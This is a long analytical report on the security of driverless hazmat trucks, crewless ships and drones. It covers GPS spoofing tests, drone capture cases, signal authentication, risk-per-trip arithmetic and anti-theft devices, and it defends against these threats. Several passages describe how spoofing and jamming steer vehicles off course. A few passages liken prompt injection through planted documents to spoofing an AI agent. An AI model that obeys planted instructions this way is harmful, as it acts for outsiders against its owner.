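When thieves stop a truck, the driver is usually the only witness. A driverless truck's cameras may record them, but someone has to be watching, understand what is happening and send help. PHMSA expects that one remote pilot may monitor several drones at once, and a trucking company would save little on wages unless it did something similar. An operator who divides an hour evenly between ten trucks can give each one six minutes. Alarms can direct the operator to the right truck, but only if the designers foresaw that kind of trouble. The link can also fail. The attorneys general note that rural areas may lack reliable mobile coverage, and police also have farther to travel there.

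On-the-spot judgement is harder to replace than observation. In the data of Devoid and colleagues, crews caught and contained three of the seven incidents on ships during the voyage. On aircraft, passengers or crew generally noticed the smoke, fire or fumes, and most of the flights then diverted and landed without further trouble. These incidents were leaks and fires rather than attacks, but they show that people aboard often deal with problems early enough to keep them small. A database of serious incidents will omit many of the problems they solved completely. Similarly, the 75% estimate for road transport counts the accidents that drivers caused but not those they avoided.

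Automated vehicles are also more predictable. A driver who feels uneasy about a car behind him can skip his usual stop or drive to a police station. Software responds to the same situation in much the same way each time, so anyone who watches enough trips can learn what it will do. Some safety measures would also make seizure easier. The firefighters' union wanted automated vehicles to keep to routes approved in advance. This would steer dangerous loads away from crowded places, but attackers could use the routes to find the vehicles. The attorneys general want emergency crews to learn how to unlock and operate the vehicles. Crews need that knowledge at a crash, but each person who has it could misuse or leak it.

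Remote control adds a danger that a fleet of human drivers doesn't have. A thief would have to rob a hundred drivers separately, but someone who seizes a control system that directs a hundred trucks may gain all of them without going near a road. Central control also lets the company repair a weakness in every truck at once, while retraining a hundred drivers takes months and some will forget. This favours the defender when the company finds the weakness first. False signals can also be used to take over individual vehicles from a distance, and this has happened.

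### Crewless ships and pirates

To pirates, a ship's crew can be an obstacle or a prize. Somali pirates, who were most active from about 2008 to 2012, made their money mainly by holding ships and their crews for ransom. Gangs in the Gulf of Guinea have stolen fuel from tankers, and in later years they have often taken crew members ashore and demanded payment for their release. Removing the crew would end these kidnappings. It would make Somali-style piracy less profitable but not worthless, because owners would still pay something to recover a valuable ship and its cargo. It would also make stealing fuel easier, because there would be no lookouts aboard.

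Crews have also frustrated pirates by locking themselves in a fortified room and shutting down the engines, which left the attackers with a ship they couldn't sail. This works only if a navy comes to the rescue. A navy could act more freely against pirates on a crewless ship because there would be no hostages to endanger, and the pirates would lose the bargaining power that usually gives them time. But the ship would need some other way to stop its engines and keep boarders from restarting them. If the nearest warship is a day away, the boarders might have a full day on the ship with no one to stop them.

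Crewless cargo ships have sailed too little to test these arguments about incentives. In 2019 Devoid and colleagues found only four uncrewed surface vessels designed to carry goods, and only two of the projects involved substantial cargo. At the time, Rolls-Royce planned a remote-controlled ocean-going ship for 2030 and a fully autonomous one for 2035. When PHMSA published its notice, it knew of no highly automated vessel carrying hazardous materials in US waters, and it expected a mandatory international code for autonomous ships to take effect in January 2028.

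A truck loaded with explosives is more like the fuel tanker than the Somali ransom case, because attackers want the cargo. Similarly, they would target an AI agent for its access to a company's payments. Removing the person from these targets removes an obstacle but leaves the motive for attacking. The argument that there is no one left to kidnap is therefore much weaker for dangerous cargo, though it is strong at sea.

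### Risk per trip

All of these arguments concern one of three quantities, which multiply to give the expected harm from seizure on a single trip:

risk per trip = chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds × average harm if it succeeds

Fewer rest stops reduce the chance of an attempt. The absence of a witness probably makes success more likely, and it can increase the harm as well, because the owner may learn of the loss later. Having no driver to injure reduces the harm. The total can go either way, as the example below illustrates. **Every figure in it is invented.**

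| | With a driver | Driverless, attempts fall by 60% | Driverless, attempts fall by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attempt | 1 in 10,000 | 0.4 in 10,000 | 0.8 in 10,000 |
| Chance of success | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Average harm | $2 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Risk per trip | $100 | $70 | $140 |

With a driver, the risk is 0.0001 × 0.5 × $2 million, or $100. Both driverless versions assume that an attempt is more likely to succeed and does more harm. They differ only in how many thieves try, but one lowers the risk by 30% and the other raises it by 40%. On these figures, removing the driver lowers the risk only if attempts fall by more than about 43%.

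The three quantities also influence one another. If driverless trucks prove easy to rob, thieves will hear about it and more will try, so an early fall in attempts could reverse. The harm also depends heavily on the cargo. In the 2012 survey data that Devoid and colleagues used, petrol made up about 66% of the hazardous tonnage on American roads, and other flammable liquids, including diesel, made up 17%. Blasting explosives accounted for about 0.1%. An average over all hazardous trips would mostly reflect fuel deliveries, so a regulator needs a separate estimate for each kind of load.

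We have no real values for any line of the table, and existing theft records cannot supply them. Driverless trucks have no theft history with hazardous cargo because companies have so far tested them almost entirely with other goods. The first line is the most urgent to fill in because the answer depends heavily on it. Companies could provide a rough figure from ordinary freight by reporting attempted thefts per million miles for trucks with and without drivers.

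An average per trip also hides the danger of a shared control system. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company has 400 driverless trucks on the road at any time and runs 100,000 trips a year, and that each trip has a one-in-a-million chance of being under way when someone seizes the whole fleet. At $2.5 million of harm per truck, this adds only $2.50 to the risk of a trip, far less than ordinary theft does. But a single seizure would take all 400 trucks and cause $1 billion of harm. On these numbers, a seizure would happen about once in 4,000 years, so decades without one would provide almost no evidence about whether the estimate was right.

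The same formula works for an AI agent, with a job in place of a trip. The first term changes most. A truck thief has to be on the right road at the right time and risks arrest, so fewer stops mean fewer chances to steal. Someone who plants instructions in documents can reach many agents with little effort or risk, and an agent that works without pausing gives him no fewer opportunities. An owner who removes the human from an agent's work therefore can't count on fewer attempts to offset the lost protection, and has to reduce the chance of success or the harm instead.

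## Unmanned vehicles that were deceived or captured

Outsiders have three main ways to seize an unmanned vehicle. They can send its sensors false data so that it steers itself to the wrong place, break or take over the link its remote operator uses to control it, or catch it physically, for example in a net. Researchers have publicly demonstrated the first method, and American authorities deployed equipment for the other two at the 2026 football World Cup. Wartime cases are harder to interpret because wreckage seldom shows who or what sent a vehicle off course.

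### How a false position steers a vehicle

Most civil drones find their position with a satellite navigation system such as GPS. The autopilot repeatedly compares this position with the planned one and moves the drone to close the gap. If the satellite position is wrong, the autopilot steers the drone off course. For example, a drone may be directly above the straight road it has been ordered to follow when false signals place it 50 metres to the left. The autopilot then moves it 50 metres to the right, and its records show it directly above the road.

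Nobody has broken the command link in this example. The autopilot is correctly carrying out the operator's unchanged orders, so a stronger password or better encryption on the link would not help. The operator may see nothing wrong, because the drone reports the same false position to the control room. An AI agent that follows instructions planted in a document is in much the same situation, since its login and its connection to its owner remain intact.

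Spoofing means sending false signals that a receiver accepts as real. Jamming is cruder and drowns out the real signal. Civil GPS is open to spoofing because its signals carry no proof of where they came from. At a July 2012 hearing, Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, compared them to Monopoly money, which has a detailed design but no protection against counterfeiting (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Using Unmanned Aerial Systems Within the Homeland*, 2013). Military GPS uses separate, encrypted signals, which are far harder to fake.

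### The Texas drone test of June 2012

Humphreys and his students took control of a hovering drone in this way at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. According to UT Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012), the US Department of Homeland Security invited them to try, but the team may have proposed the idea. Daniel Shepard, the graduate student who led the work, recalled in The Daily Texan's *UT researchers hack yacht’s GPS system* (2013) that they had expected the department to refuse outright, but their contact there was excited about it.

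*Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes tests on a small, unmodified helicopter drone that belonged to the university and was similar to those police forces used. On 19 June, while the drone hovered on autopilot, the team sent false signals indicating that it was rising. The autopilot compensated, and the drone dropped towards the desert floor. A safety pilot stood by to keep it from going out of control. Across these tests and others at the university, the team showed that it could move the drone in all three dimensions for short periods.

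A thief would need to do much more than the test showed, because the drone would have to come down intact at a chosen place. The test drone was hovering rather than travelling, and the team knew where it was. Shepard and colleagues write that making a drone crash by spoofing is not difficult but that steering it precisely is, because the attacker has to keep track of its true position and predict how its autopilot will react. A crash may be enough for an attacker who only wants to do harm, since it could release toxic chemicals if the drone were carrying them.

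In 2012 few people could have repeated the test. The team estimated that more than a hundred university researchers worldwide knew enough to build comparable equipment from scratch with a year of dedicated work. But it warned that research tools were making the job easier, and that much simpler equipment could confuse a drone without capturing it smoothly.

The test mattered politically because Congress had told the government in February 2012 to plan for civil drones in national airspace by September 2015. Humphreys testified a month after the test and recommended that civil drones heavier than 18 pounds, other than recreational ones, have navigation systems that resist spoofing. This would not have covered the test drone, which weighed about 10 pounds. He also recommended that critical infrastructure that relies on GPS be resistant to spoofing, and that DHS pay for a digital signature in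 at least one civil GPS signal so that receivers could check its origin.

DHS declined to testify. Its officials had told the subcommittee's staff that the department had no role in the domestic use of drones, although it had just hosted the demonstration. Inside GNSS, a trade publication on satellite navigation, reported that the subcommittee seemed ready to push DHS into a larger role. The test's clearest effect was therefore to draw the attention of the people writing the drone rules to spoofing. The signature took much longer, and Europe was the first to introduce one.

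### A yacht with its crew aboard

After Humphreys gave a talk in March 2013, Andrew Schofield, the captain of the 65-metre yacht White Rose of Drachs, invited the team to try the same thing on his ship. The team ran the tests in late June and early July, Ars Technica reported, while the yacht was sailing from Monaco to Rhodes.

UT Austin News' *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* (2013) describes how false navigation signals led a yacht's crew to steer it off course. When the navigation display falsely showed the yacht drifting slightly from its planned line, the crew corrected the heading. Each correction moved the yacht away from that line, and it ended up on a parallel track hundreds of metres away. The equipment gave no alarm because it could not distinguish the false signals from the real ones.

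The people aboard had evidence that something was wrong. Humphreys said they could all feel the ship turn, and its wake visibly curved, but the chart showed a straight line and the crew relied on the chart. As guardians, they were present and attentive, but they missed the deception because everything they were paying attention to came from the deceived receiver. A second person watching the same screen would not have helped, but an officer who regularly compared the chart with a compass or a landmark might have caught it.

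The yacht experiment was an unfair test of human vigilance. It involved only one ship, whose captain was willing, and anyone aboard who knew about the experiment had little reason to raise an alarm. A crew sailing through a narrow channel would also probably look out of the window more often than one on the open sea. Still, the experiment shows that a human guardian is not automatically an independent check on a machine. A truck driver is better placed than the yacht's crew because he can see road signs and usually knows the route.

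### The disputed capture of the RQ-170

In December 2011, Iran displayed a nearly intact RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth drone that the US Central Intelligence Agency had been flying from Afghanistan. How the drone came down is still disputed.

The detailed Iranian version comes from one anonymous engineer, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. He said that Iranian specialists jammed the drone's communications, which forced it onto autopilot, and then spoofed its GPS so that it landed in Iran as if it were at its home base. He said the drone's underside was damaged because the altitudes of the two places differed by a few metres. His account fits the visible damage, but a rough landing after an engine failure would fit it too.

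American officials blamed a malfunction. Fox News' *Iran Hijacked Spy Drone With GPS Hack?* (dated 2015, but reported in December 2011) quotes a senior official who called the hijacking claim "ludicrous". But the officials could not explain to the Monitor how Iran had obtained the drone in such good condition. Both governments had obvious reasons to prefer their own account.

Independent experts mostly thought the Iranian story was possible but overstated. Robert Densmore, a former electronic warfare specialist in the US Navy, told the Monitor that redirecting a drone in this way was certainly possible, though not easy. WIRED's *Iran's Alleged Drone Hack* (2011), which features an interview with Humphreys, advised readers to be skeptical of the claim but accepted that it was not implausible. Stephen Trimble, an aviation analyst, told Fox News that the drone might simply have run out of fuel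 and malfunctioned.

Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian claim "highly questionable", because the drone should have been using the encrypted military signals. They also mention a conjecture that the drone was programmed to fall back on civil GPS whenever it lost those signals, in which case jamming them would have made it vulnerable to spoofing. Nobody outside the American programme has shown that it worked that way. The White Sands test, six months later, proved that spoofing could be used to capture a civil drone. That makes the Iranian claim somewhat more believable, but it is not evidence about military drones.

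In 2019, Iranian media published footage from American drones and quoted a commander who said his forces had taken control of seven or eight of them. *Has Iran Been Hacking U.S. Drones?*, by Bellingcat, an investigative group that works from public sources, found that the footage was probably genuine but the claim of control was unsupported. Intercepting a drone's video is much easier than taking control of the drone. In 2008, the US military found that insurgents in Iraq were intercepting unencrypted video from its drones, but there was no sign that the insurgents could steer them.

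### Drones off course in the Baltic

The war in Ukraine has produced many more cases. Ukraine attacks Russian oil terminals near the Baltic Sea with long-range drones. Russia defends itself partly by jamming and spoofing, and some of the drones have come down in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania.

Estonia carried out a full criminal investigation of a drone that crashed in a field there in August 2025. The head of the security service soon said there was reason to believe Russia had pushed a Ukrainian drone off course by electronic means, according to LRT's *Suspected Ukrainian drone wreck found in Estonia* (2025). Prosecutors closed the case in December without confirming this. The evidence pointed to a Ukrainian drone, and nothing suggested that Estonia was its target, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Estonia scrambled jets over a drone no official has identified*, which cites reports by Estonia's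 public broadcaster. Investigators had the wreckage, explosive residue and residents' sound recordings, but could not determine the drone's exact route or whose actions had brought it there. Going further would have required legal help from Russia, which was not available.

In March 2026, Ukrainian drones came down in all three Baltic states within three days, and one hit the chimney of a power plant in Estonia. *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026), by the Warsaw research institute OSW, names Russian electronic warfare as the likely cause. Lithuania's radar had not detected the drone that crashed there.

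On 7 May, drones damaged four empty oil tanks at Rēzekne in Latvia. The next day, the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned aerial vehicles from russia enter Latvian airspace* (2026) reported that two had crashed and a third had left the country, and that nobody could yet confirm where they came from. Three days after the strike, Ukraine's foreign minister acknowledged that the drones were Ukrainian and blamed Russia for deliberately redirecting them (Höller, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, 2026). Latvia's defence minister resigned over the incident. Ukraine had no reason to invent the acknowledgement, so it is good evidence of whose drones they were. The claim that Russia redirected them is less reliable, because Ukraine benefits if Russia takes the blame.

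A Latvian officer later noticed that both drones had hit the same spot and suggested that they might have had AI components, according to European Pravda's *Latvia suggests AI component may have caused stray Ukrainian drones* (2026). This is a guess, since two drones with the same target and the same navigation error could also arrive at the same wrong place.

Twelve days after the Rēzekne strike, a Romanian fighter jet shot down a drone, again probably Ukrainian, over central Estonia. Russia was spoofing and jamming heavily at the time, according to the Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026), but that does not establish why the drone entered Estonia. In some cases even the drone's nationality remains unknown. When one briefly entered Latvia on 27 November, the military sent up an interceptor drone, which returned without identifying where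 the intruder came from (Cole, 2026, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*).

It is unclear whether Russia steers drones into its neighbours on purpose. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, regards the stray flights mainly as a by-product of Russian air defence, and points out that only a few of the hundreds of drones sent towards north-western Russia have crossed into neighbouring countries. The small number also fits the Texas team's finding that disturbing a drone is much easier than guiding it. But Russia might be able to redirect drones and choose to do so rarely.

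Carriers should take the by-product explanation seriously because signals meant for one vehicle can mislead any other vehicle that receives them. A driverless load near a conflict could therefore end up in the wrong hands even if nobody planned to seize it.

### Lost links and caught drones

Russia lost an S-70 Okhotnik, an experimental combat drone weighing more than 20 tonnes, over eastern Ukraine in October 2024. It went astray and a Russian fighter apparently shot it down, presumably to keep it from the Ukrainians, according to the BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine*. Analysts thought Russia had probably lost control of it, possibly because of Ukrainian jamming. British defence intelligence also concluded that Russia had lost control (Kostina and Kizilov (2024), *UK Defence Intelligence comments on Russia downing its own latest drone*). Neither Russia nor Ukraine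 officially explained the incident, so the jamming is unconfirmed.

Shooting down the S-70 drone only partly worked. The War Zone's *Why Did Russia Just Shoot Down Its Own Fighter-Sized S-70 Hunter Drone* (2024) collects posts showing that Ukrainian forces recovered large, fairly intact pieces. Destruction is a crude form of use denial, and it is not an option for a vehicle carrying explosives or toxic gas, because destroying the vehicle could release them.

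Governments also seize drones. At the 2026 World Cup in the United States, the authorities had systems that could take over a drone's control link and land it at a set place, and others that could catch it in a net and tow it away. *Playbook or Rental?* (2026), from the Washington research centre CSIS, explains that they preferred capture because a drone shot down or jammed over a packed stadium could fall on the crowd. Officials also expected a commander to have roughly 90 seconds to decide what to do, which is too little time to find out what the drone is carrying.

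Federal agencies seized more than 700 drones during the World Cup, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates Successful Counter-Drone Efforts* (2026). They detected more than 1,600, according to Police1's *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup* (2026). Neither figure shows how often link takeover succeeded, because the seizures could include drones that ground teams around the venues confiscated directly from pilots. Most of the pilots were careless amateurs, and their drones are probably much easier to take over than a vehicle whose owner expects an attack.

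### Signals that carry proof of origin

Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, now lets civil users authenticate its navigation messages, as Humphreys asked for in 2012. Its Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) became operational on 24 July 2025 and was the first such open service to cover the world, according to *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication service worldwide*, from EUSPA, the EU agency that runs Galileo. The satellites add a digital signature to their ordinary messages. A forger who copies the message format cannot produce this signature, so a receiver with Galileo's public keys can check that a message came from Galileo and that nobody has altered it.

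OSNMA lets the receiver recognise data that lacks a valid signature, and the vehicle then needs some other way to navigate. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) explains that OSNMA does not stop anyone from transmitting false signals or protect against jamming.

OSNMA also authenticates only the content of the satellites' messages, while a receiver calculates its position from both that content and the time the signals take to arrive. Galileo's planned Signal Authentication Service will authenticate the signals used to measure that time too. Internal testing began in December 2025, and the plan was to encrypt the relevant signal on nearly all the satellites during 2026 (European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025)). In July 2026 the service was still listed among future improvements.

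Trucks were among the first vehicles to get OSNMA. Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the EU has needed a tachograph, the device that records driving times, with OSNMA built in. This makes it harder to falsify the record of where a truck has been, but it does not protect an autopilot that takes its position from a different receiver.

An American advisory board has recommended a similar authentication service for GPS, but the United States had not established one when Galileo's went live, according to the RNT Foundation's *Galileo OSNMA Initial Service is now Operational!* (2025). Galileo's operators plan to provide some of this protection by authenticating GPS navigation data through their own satellites.

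### Checking one sensor against another

A vehicle can also check its satellite position against sensors that a false satellite signal cannot affect. Inertial sensors measure its acceleration and turning, an altimeter measures air pressure, and cameras can recognise landmarks. Having these sensors is not enough, because the team at White Sands brought down a drone that carried an altimeter, a magnetic compass and inertial sensors.

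This happened because its software blended the readings into one estimate. It took height from the altimeter rather than GPS, but it still used the vertical speed from GPS, and the false speed distorted the estimate. A simplified example with invented numbers shows the general problem. A drone has orders to hover at 20 metres, and its software averages the altimeter reading with a GPS height that is 20 metres too high. The average is 10 metres too high, so the autopilot settles at a true height of 10 metres. The accurate altimeter halves the error but doesn't reveal it. Software that compared the two readings before averaging them would find the 20-metre disagreement and could stop using GPS.

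The designer has to decide how much disagreement to tolerate. Buildings reflect satellite signals and cause harmless errors, which Shepard and colleagues say are hard to distinguish from spoofing, particularly in a moving receiver. A limit strict enough to catch small deviations like the yacht's would therefore constantly stop vehicles in cities. Inertial sensors become less accurate the longer they run without a correction, so they are a better check over minutes than over hours. Road vehicles can also use cameras, which can show that a truck is on a motorway when its receiver places it in a field.

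### When the signals stop

A vehicle that loses its command link or rejects its satellite position needs instructions that its owner set in advance. A drone might hover, land or fly home, and a truck might pull over. Shepard and colleagues recommend pairing spoofing detection with a way to operate without GPS, because detecting a false signal is of little use if the autopilot has no other way to navigate.

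The fallback must not depend on a weaker source than the one it replaces. The Iranian engineer's account, whether or not it is true, describes this mistake. A drone that flies home after losing its link is safe only if it can still locate home correctly. If it relies on unauthenticated signals to do so, an outsider can use jamming to force it from a well-protected mode into a poorly protected one.

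Safety and security can also require different fallbacks. When a driverless truck fails, stopping at once is usually safest for traffic, but an attacker who caused the failure may be waiting there. Driving on to a guarded site protects the cargo better, provided the truck can still navigate reliably. A carrier could choose such sites along the route before departure, much as American rules already let drivers leave explosives in approved safe havens. The truck would then stop immediately only if a failure made it unsafe to drive.

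## Protection built into the vehicle and the cargo

When a driverless truck stops in a remote place, only its own equipment protects the load until help arrives. Barriers slow thieves down, seals show that someone has opened the cargo, tracking shows where the truck is, and a remote shutdown can stop thieves from driving it away. The last protection is use denial, which makes the load useless to thieves if they escape with it.

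### Principles from nuclear transport

The most developed guidance is for nuclear material. The IAEA's *Security of Nuclear Material in Transport* (2015), which does not bind governments, divides protection into deterrence, detection, assessment, delay and response. Assessment, the step that failed at Hugging Face, means working out whether an alarm needs a response.

The guide recommends graded protection, with stricter measures for more dangerous material. It also recommends defence in depth, so that a thief who gets past one layer of protection still faces another. The security plan for a shipment is confidential, and each organisation should see only the parts that concern its own work. Carriers should vary their times and routes. That advice conflicts with the firefighters' call for pre-approved routes, unless regulators approve several for each trip.

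Guards travelling with the load or forces based elsewhere may respond to an attack. Where a country limits the number of guards or their weapons, the IAEA advises relying more on a vehicle that can resist attack until help comes. A vehicle with nobody aboard would depend entirely on that resistance until help came, which the IAEA's guide does not propose. For the most dangerous nuclear material, the IAEA expects the guards, vehicle, communications, control centre and response forces to work as one system.

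### Delay

A locked and reinforced cargo compartment does the work of a driver who refuses to unload. Nobody can frighten it or lie to it, but anyone with enough time and the right tools can open it. A later guide, the IAEA's *Security of Nuclear and Other Radioactive Material in Transport* (2024), therefore has experts check whether a system can delay attackers long enough for response forces to arrive. It can if:

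time the barrier holds after the alarm > time to assess the alarm + time for help to arrive

In a hypothetical example, thieves need 40 minutes to open a compartment, and an alarm goes off five minutes after they start, leaving 35 minutes to stop them. If an operator takes five minutes to confirm the alarm and the police take 25 minutes to get there, they arrive with five minutes to spare. If the alarm goes off ten minutes later, they arrive five minutes too late. The time thieves spend on a barrier before anyone notices them does not help the defender, so strengthening the door is a poor substitute for detecting them early.

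The calculation also assumes that the truck stays where it is. Thieves who can move it somewhere nobody will look have as long as they like.

### Seals

A seal on a container door helps a guardian notice a break-in. Los Alamos National Laboratory explains that seals record entry but, unlike locks, are not meant to prevent it. They are useful against a quiet theft, such as a few drums lifted off at a fuel stop, but not against thieves who take the whole truck and don't care who finds out.

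Seals are also easy to defeat. In *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002) tested hundreds of seals at Los Alamos, from cheap mechanical ones to expensive electronic ones, and quickly defeated them all with simple methods available to almost anyone. Expensive seals were not reliably better than cheap ones. According to a Los Alamos announcement, the team needed between three seconds and two hours per seal, and four minutes on average. The testers were specialists, so an ordinary thief would probably be slower. Johnston and colleagues also found that simple changes to a seal, or to how people use it, can often make it much more effective, but users almost never make them.

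Someone also has to inspect the seal. The IAEA's 2015 guide advises inspecting the vehicle before departure, after every stop and on arrival. A driverless truck has nobody to do this at the stops, so a seal broken in the first hour may go unnoticed until the end of the trip. A reliable electronic seal that reports by radio would solve this problem, but the ones the US government tried on trucks did not work well.

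### Tracking and remote shutdown

A tracking device can show a dispatcher that a truck has left its route, so noticing a theft depends less on the driver. It also makes a call for help more useful by showing the police where to go. But it depends on a signal that thieves can block. BSI's *Jalisco at the Center of Mexico’s 15% Cargo Theft Crisis* describes jamming as standard practice among cargo thieves in Jalisco. In July 2025, a truck there carrying about $104,000 worth of footwear and sports goods lost its tracking signal, and officers had to search for it physically to recover it.

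The officers probably used the place where the signal vanished to decide where to start. An operator who treats a lost signal as an alarm can therefore still get some value from a jammed tracker, but will also get false alarms in tunnels and areas with poor coverage. A later US government study found that devices for tracking detached trailers were reliable, "with few recorded failures", according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA study backs trailer tracking* (2006). But reliability in ordinary use is weak evidence that a device will work when someone is trying to make it fail.

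Remote shutdown takes the place of a driver removing the ignition key and keeping it. FreightWaves' *Avocados, auto parts and ambushes* describes a case in the Mexican state of Querétaro in which someone remotely shut down the engine of a truck carrying a stolen food shipment, but the thieves restarted it. The freight-monitoring company Overhaul was still tracking the truck, and its control centre worked with Mexico's National Guard to intercept it, rescue the driver and recover the cargo.

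The shutdown may have gained the National Guard some minutes, but the account does not include how many. It also comes from a company that sells this service and picked the case as a success, and there is no corresponding count of trucks that thieves restarted and kept. In both Mexican recoveries, people went to the truck. They found it through tracking in Querétaro, where the shutdown had failed, and by searching the area in Jalisco after tracking failed.

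A response force replaces the driver's call for help and adds strength he lacked. It fails if it is alerted too late, has too far to travel or is too weak when it arrives. Guards already at the scene can also fail. BSI reports that thieves hijacked a guarded truck in Jalisco in September 2025, although the authorities later recovered the cargo.

Shutting down a moving truck is also dangerous. FleetOwner's *FMCSA reports on remote shutdown* describes later US government tests in which the simplest devices cut the engine completely, and the vehicle's mechanical functions stopped with it, while the most sophisticated slowed the truck gradually and left the driver in control. A driverless truck would need the second kind, because its software has to keep steering and braking until the truck reaches the roadside.

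Every device of this sort also gives outsiders another possible point of attack. In *Cyber and Global Positioning System Vulnerabilities and Mitigation Strategy*, Moore, Phillips and colleagues examined how attackers might redirect, disable or steal vehicles that transport radioactive material by attacking their electronics or radio links. They confirmed one such scenario by experiment, and they recommend security checks before buying a vehicle and software that monitors its internal network. Whoever controls a remote shutdown can choose where the truck stops, so a carrier that installs one should protect it as carefully as the steering.

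### The American field test of 2002 to 2004

After the attacks of September 2001, FMCSA, the US truck safety agency, paid for a large trial of security devices on trucks carrying hazardous materials. The work began in September 2002 and led to a road test with 100 trucks from September 2003 to April 2004. American highways carried more than 800,000 hazardous shipments a day at the time, according to Government Executive's *Transportation to test hazardous material shipment technologies* (2003).

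A team led by the research organisation Battelle first sorted the threats into three categories, set out in the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's *Hazmat Safety & Security Field Operational Test* (2002):

- Theft is taking control of a load by stealth, deception or force.
- Interception is releasing or igniting a load at or near a target. The assessment treats diversion as a special case of it.
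- Legal exploitation is using the system in ways that look lawful, such as buying the material or working through insiders.

Misdirecting a load by deception could fall under any of the three, so the categories are better for planning than for counting.

The team divided the trucks equally among bulk fuel, bulk chemicals, full loads of explosives, and mixed freight that included highly hazardous goods. It fitted them with combinations of products on the market, costing about $800 to $3,500 per vehicle. The products included satellite tracking, alerts for trucks that left their route, panic buttons, driver logins by password or fingerprint, electronic seals and remote shutdown.

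Science Applications International Corporation's independent evaluation, *Hazardous Materials Safety and Security Technology Field Operational Test* (2004), found that most of the equipment worked. A panic button alerted the dispatcher within about a minute. Tracking worked as expected, but the trucks reported their positions only every 17 to 70 minutes, enough time for a truck to travel 14 to 58 miles at 50 miles per hour. The fingerprint readers often rejected drivers whose fingers were too hot, too cold or slightly out of place. The electronic seals took several minutes to operate and had trouble communicating on trucks with heavy steel doors. All these problems arose even though the evaluators only staged security incidents and nobody really tried to steal the trucks.

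No one could measure prevented attacks, so the evaluators asked 26 experts to judge how far each package would reduce a truck's vulnerability.

| Package | Bulk fuel | Mixed freight, high hazard | Bulk chemicals | Explosives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking and communications | 17% | 16% | 16% | 12% |
| The same, plus driver identification | 25% | 25% | 23% | 18% |
| Tracking and communications, plus panic button | 27% | 25% | 25% | 21% |
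| The same, plus remote shutdown | 32% | 32% | 31% | 25% |

These gains are modest. The evaluators class a reduction of 11% to 25% as low, and every package for explosives falls in that range. They conclude that technology alone could deal with about a third of the vulnerabilities at best. The experts rated the packages against theft, diversion and interception, but no longer considered legal exploitation. Equipment on a truck could do little about that anyway, because a buyer with valid papers would not set off an alarm.

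The estimates are even less encouraging for driverless trucks, which have no one aboard to press a panic button. The button adds nine or ten percentage points to the reduction, while remote shutdown adds only four to seven. A driverless truck would have only tracking and shutdown, and the published figures don't cover that combination. If shutdown adds as much without the button as with it, the reduction would be roughly 16% to 23%. Automatic alarms could make up some of the difference if they detect trouble as well as a driver does.

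The equipment is also harder to justify on cost than the evaluation suggests. For bulk fuel, the evaluators multiplied the 32% reduction by the $3.7 billion that a worst-case attack might cost, and got a benefit of about $1.2 billion, or 2.6 times the cost of the equipment. This assumes that one such attack would otherwise succeed during the three years the analysis covers. If the chance of that is below about 38% (1 ÷ 2.6), the equipment costs more than its expected security benefit. The experts thought successful attacks were likely, but no attack on that scale with a hazardous load happened in the United States over the next three years. They were probably too pessimistic, although three years is too short a period to be sure.

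Tracking cost a fuel carrier $1,188 per truck each year and saved $5,832, mainly through better use of drivers' time. The other devices mostly benefit the public, so a carrier has little commercial reason to pay for them. The evaluators also warned that if only some fleets install the equipment, attackers may target the others.

All the packages in the table depend on the same wireless link, which undermines defence in depth. If thieves can defeat each of three layers one time in ten, they get past all three once in a thousand attempts when the layers fail independently, but once in ten when one jammer disables all three. A mechanical lock that needs no signal may therefore add more protection than another device on the same link.

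### Permissive action links

Use denial, which makes a stolen item unusable, can protect the public even after a theft succeeds. The clearest example is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone with authority releases a code. War on the Rocks describes its purpose as keeping weapons safe in transit and storage, and preventing anyone who gets hold of one from detonating it.

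The idea arose because nuclear weapons were poorly guarded. By 1960 the United States had placed them at allied bases in Europe, where American officers were supposed to keep control of them. Members of Congress who inspected the bases that year feared that an unstable government or a group of rebel officers might seize a weapon. Their chairman, Chet Holifield, later told a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that the American control was "just a token custody". Harold Agnew, one of the group's scientific consultants, suggested an electronic lock under American control. President Kennedy halted further deployments to the allies until plans for such locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

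In June 1962, Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, including those for American forces. His decision is in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), together with a memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who set out four possible aims in order of difficulty:

1. stopping a single deranged person
2. meeting the legal and political requirements for American control
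3. preventing unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or battle
4. making a weapon unusable if an organised group or a foreign power seized it by force

Wiesner thought the available equipment would stop individuals and deter troops, but that meeting the fourth aim would require further development. The first locks were therefore weakest against the seizures that had worried Congress. The government gave the programme the highest national priority in March 1963.

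Military leaders objected that a lock might also stop legitimate use. At the 1962 hearing, General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, accepted that the locks were useful in some places. But he expected communications to be fragile in a nuclear war, and he did not want American forces to be unable to use their own weapons because an explosion had destroyed a headquarters. Even Holifield's committee, which had asked for the locks, opposed putting them on weapons aboard American ships. The Navy used another safeguard on some weapons but considered it intolerable for submarine missiles because of the "penalty to readiness", according to a declassified laboratory history that the National Security Archive (2022) released.

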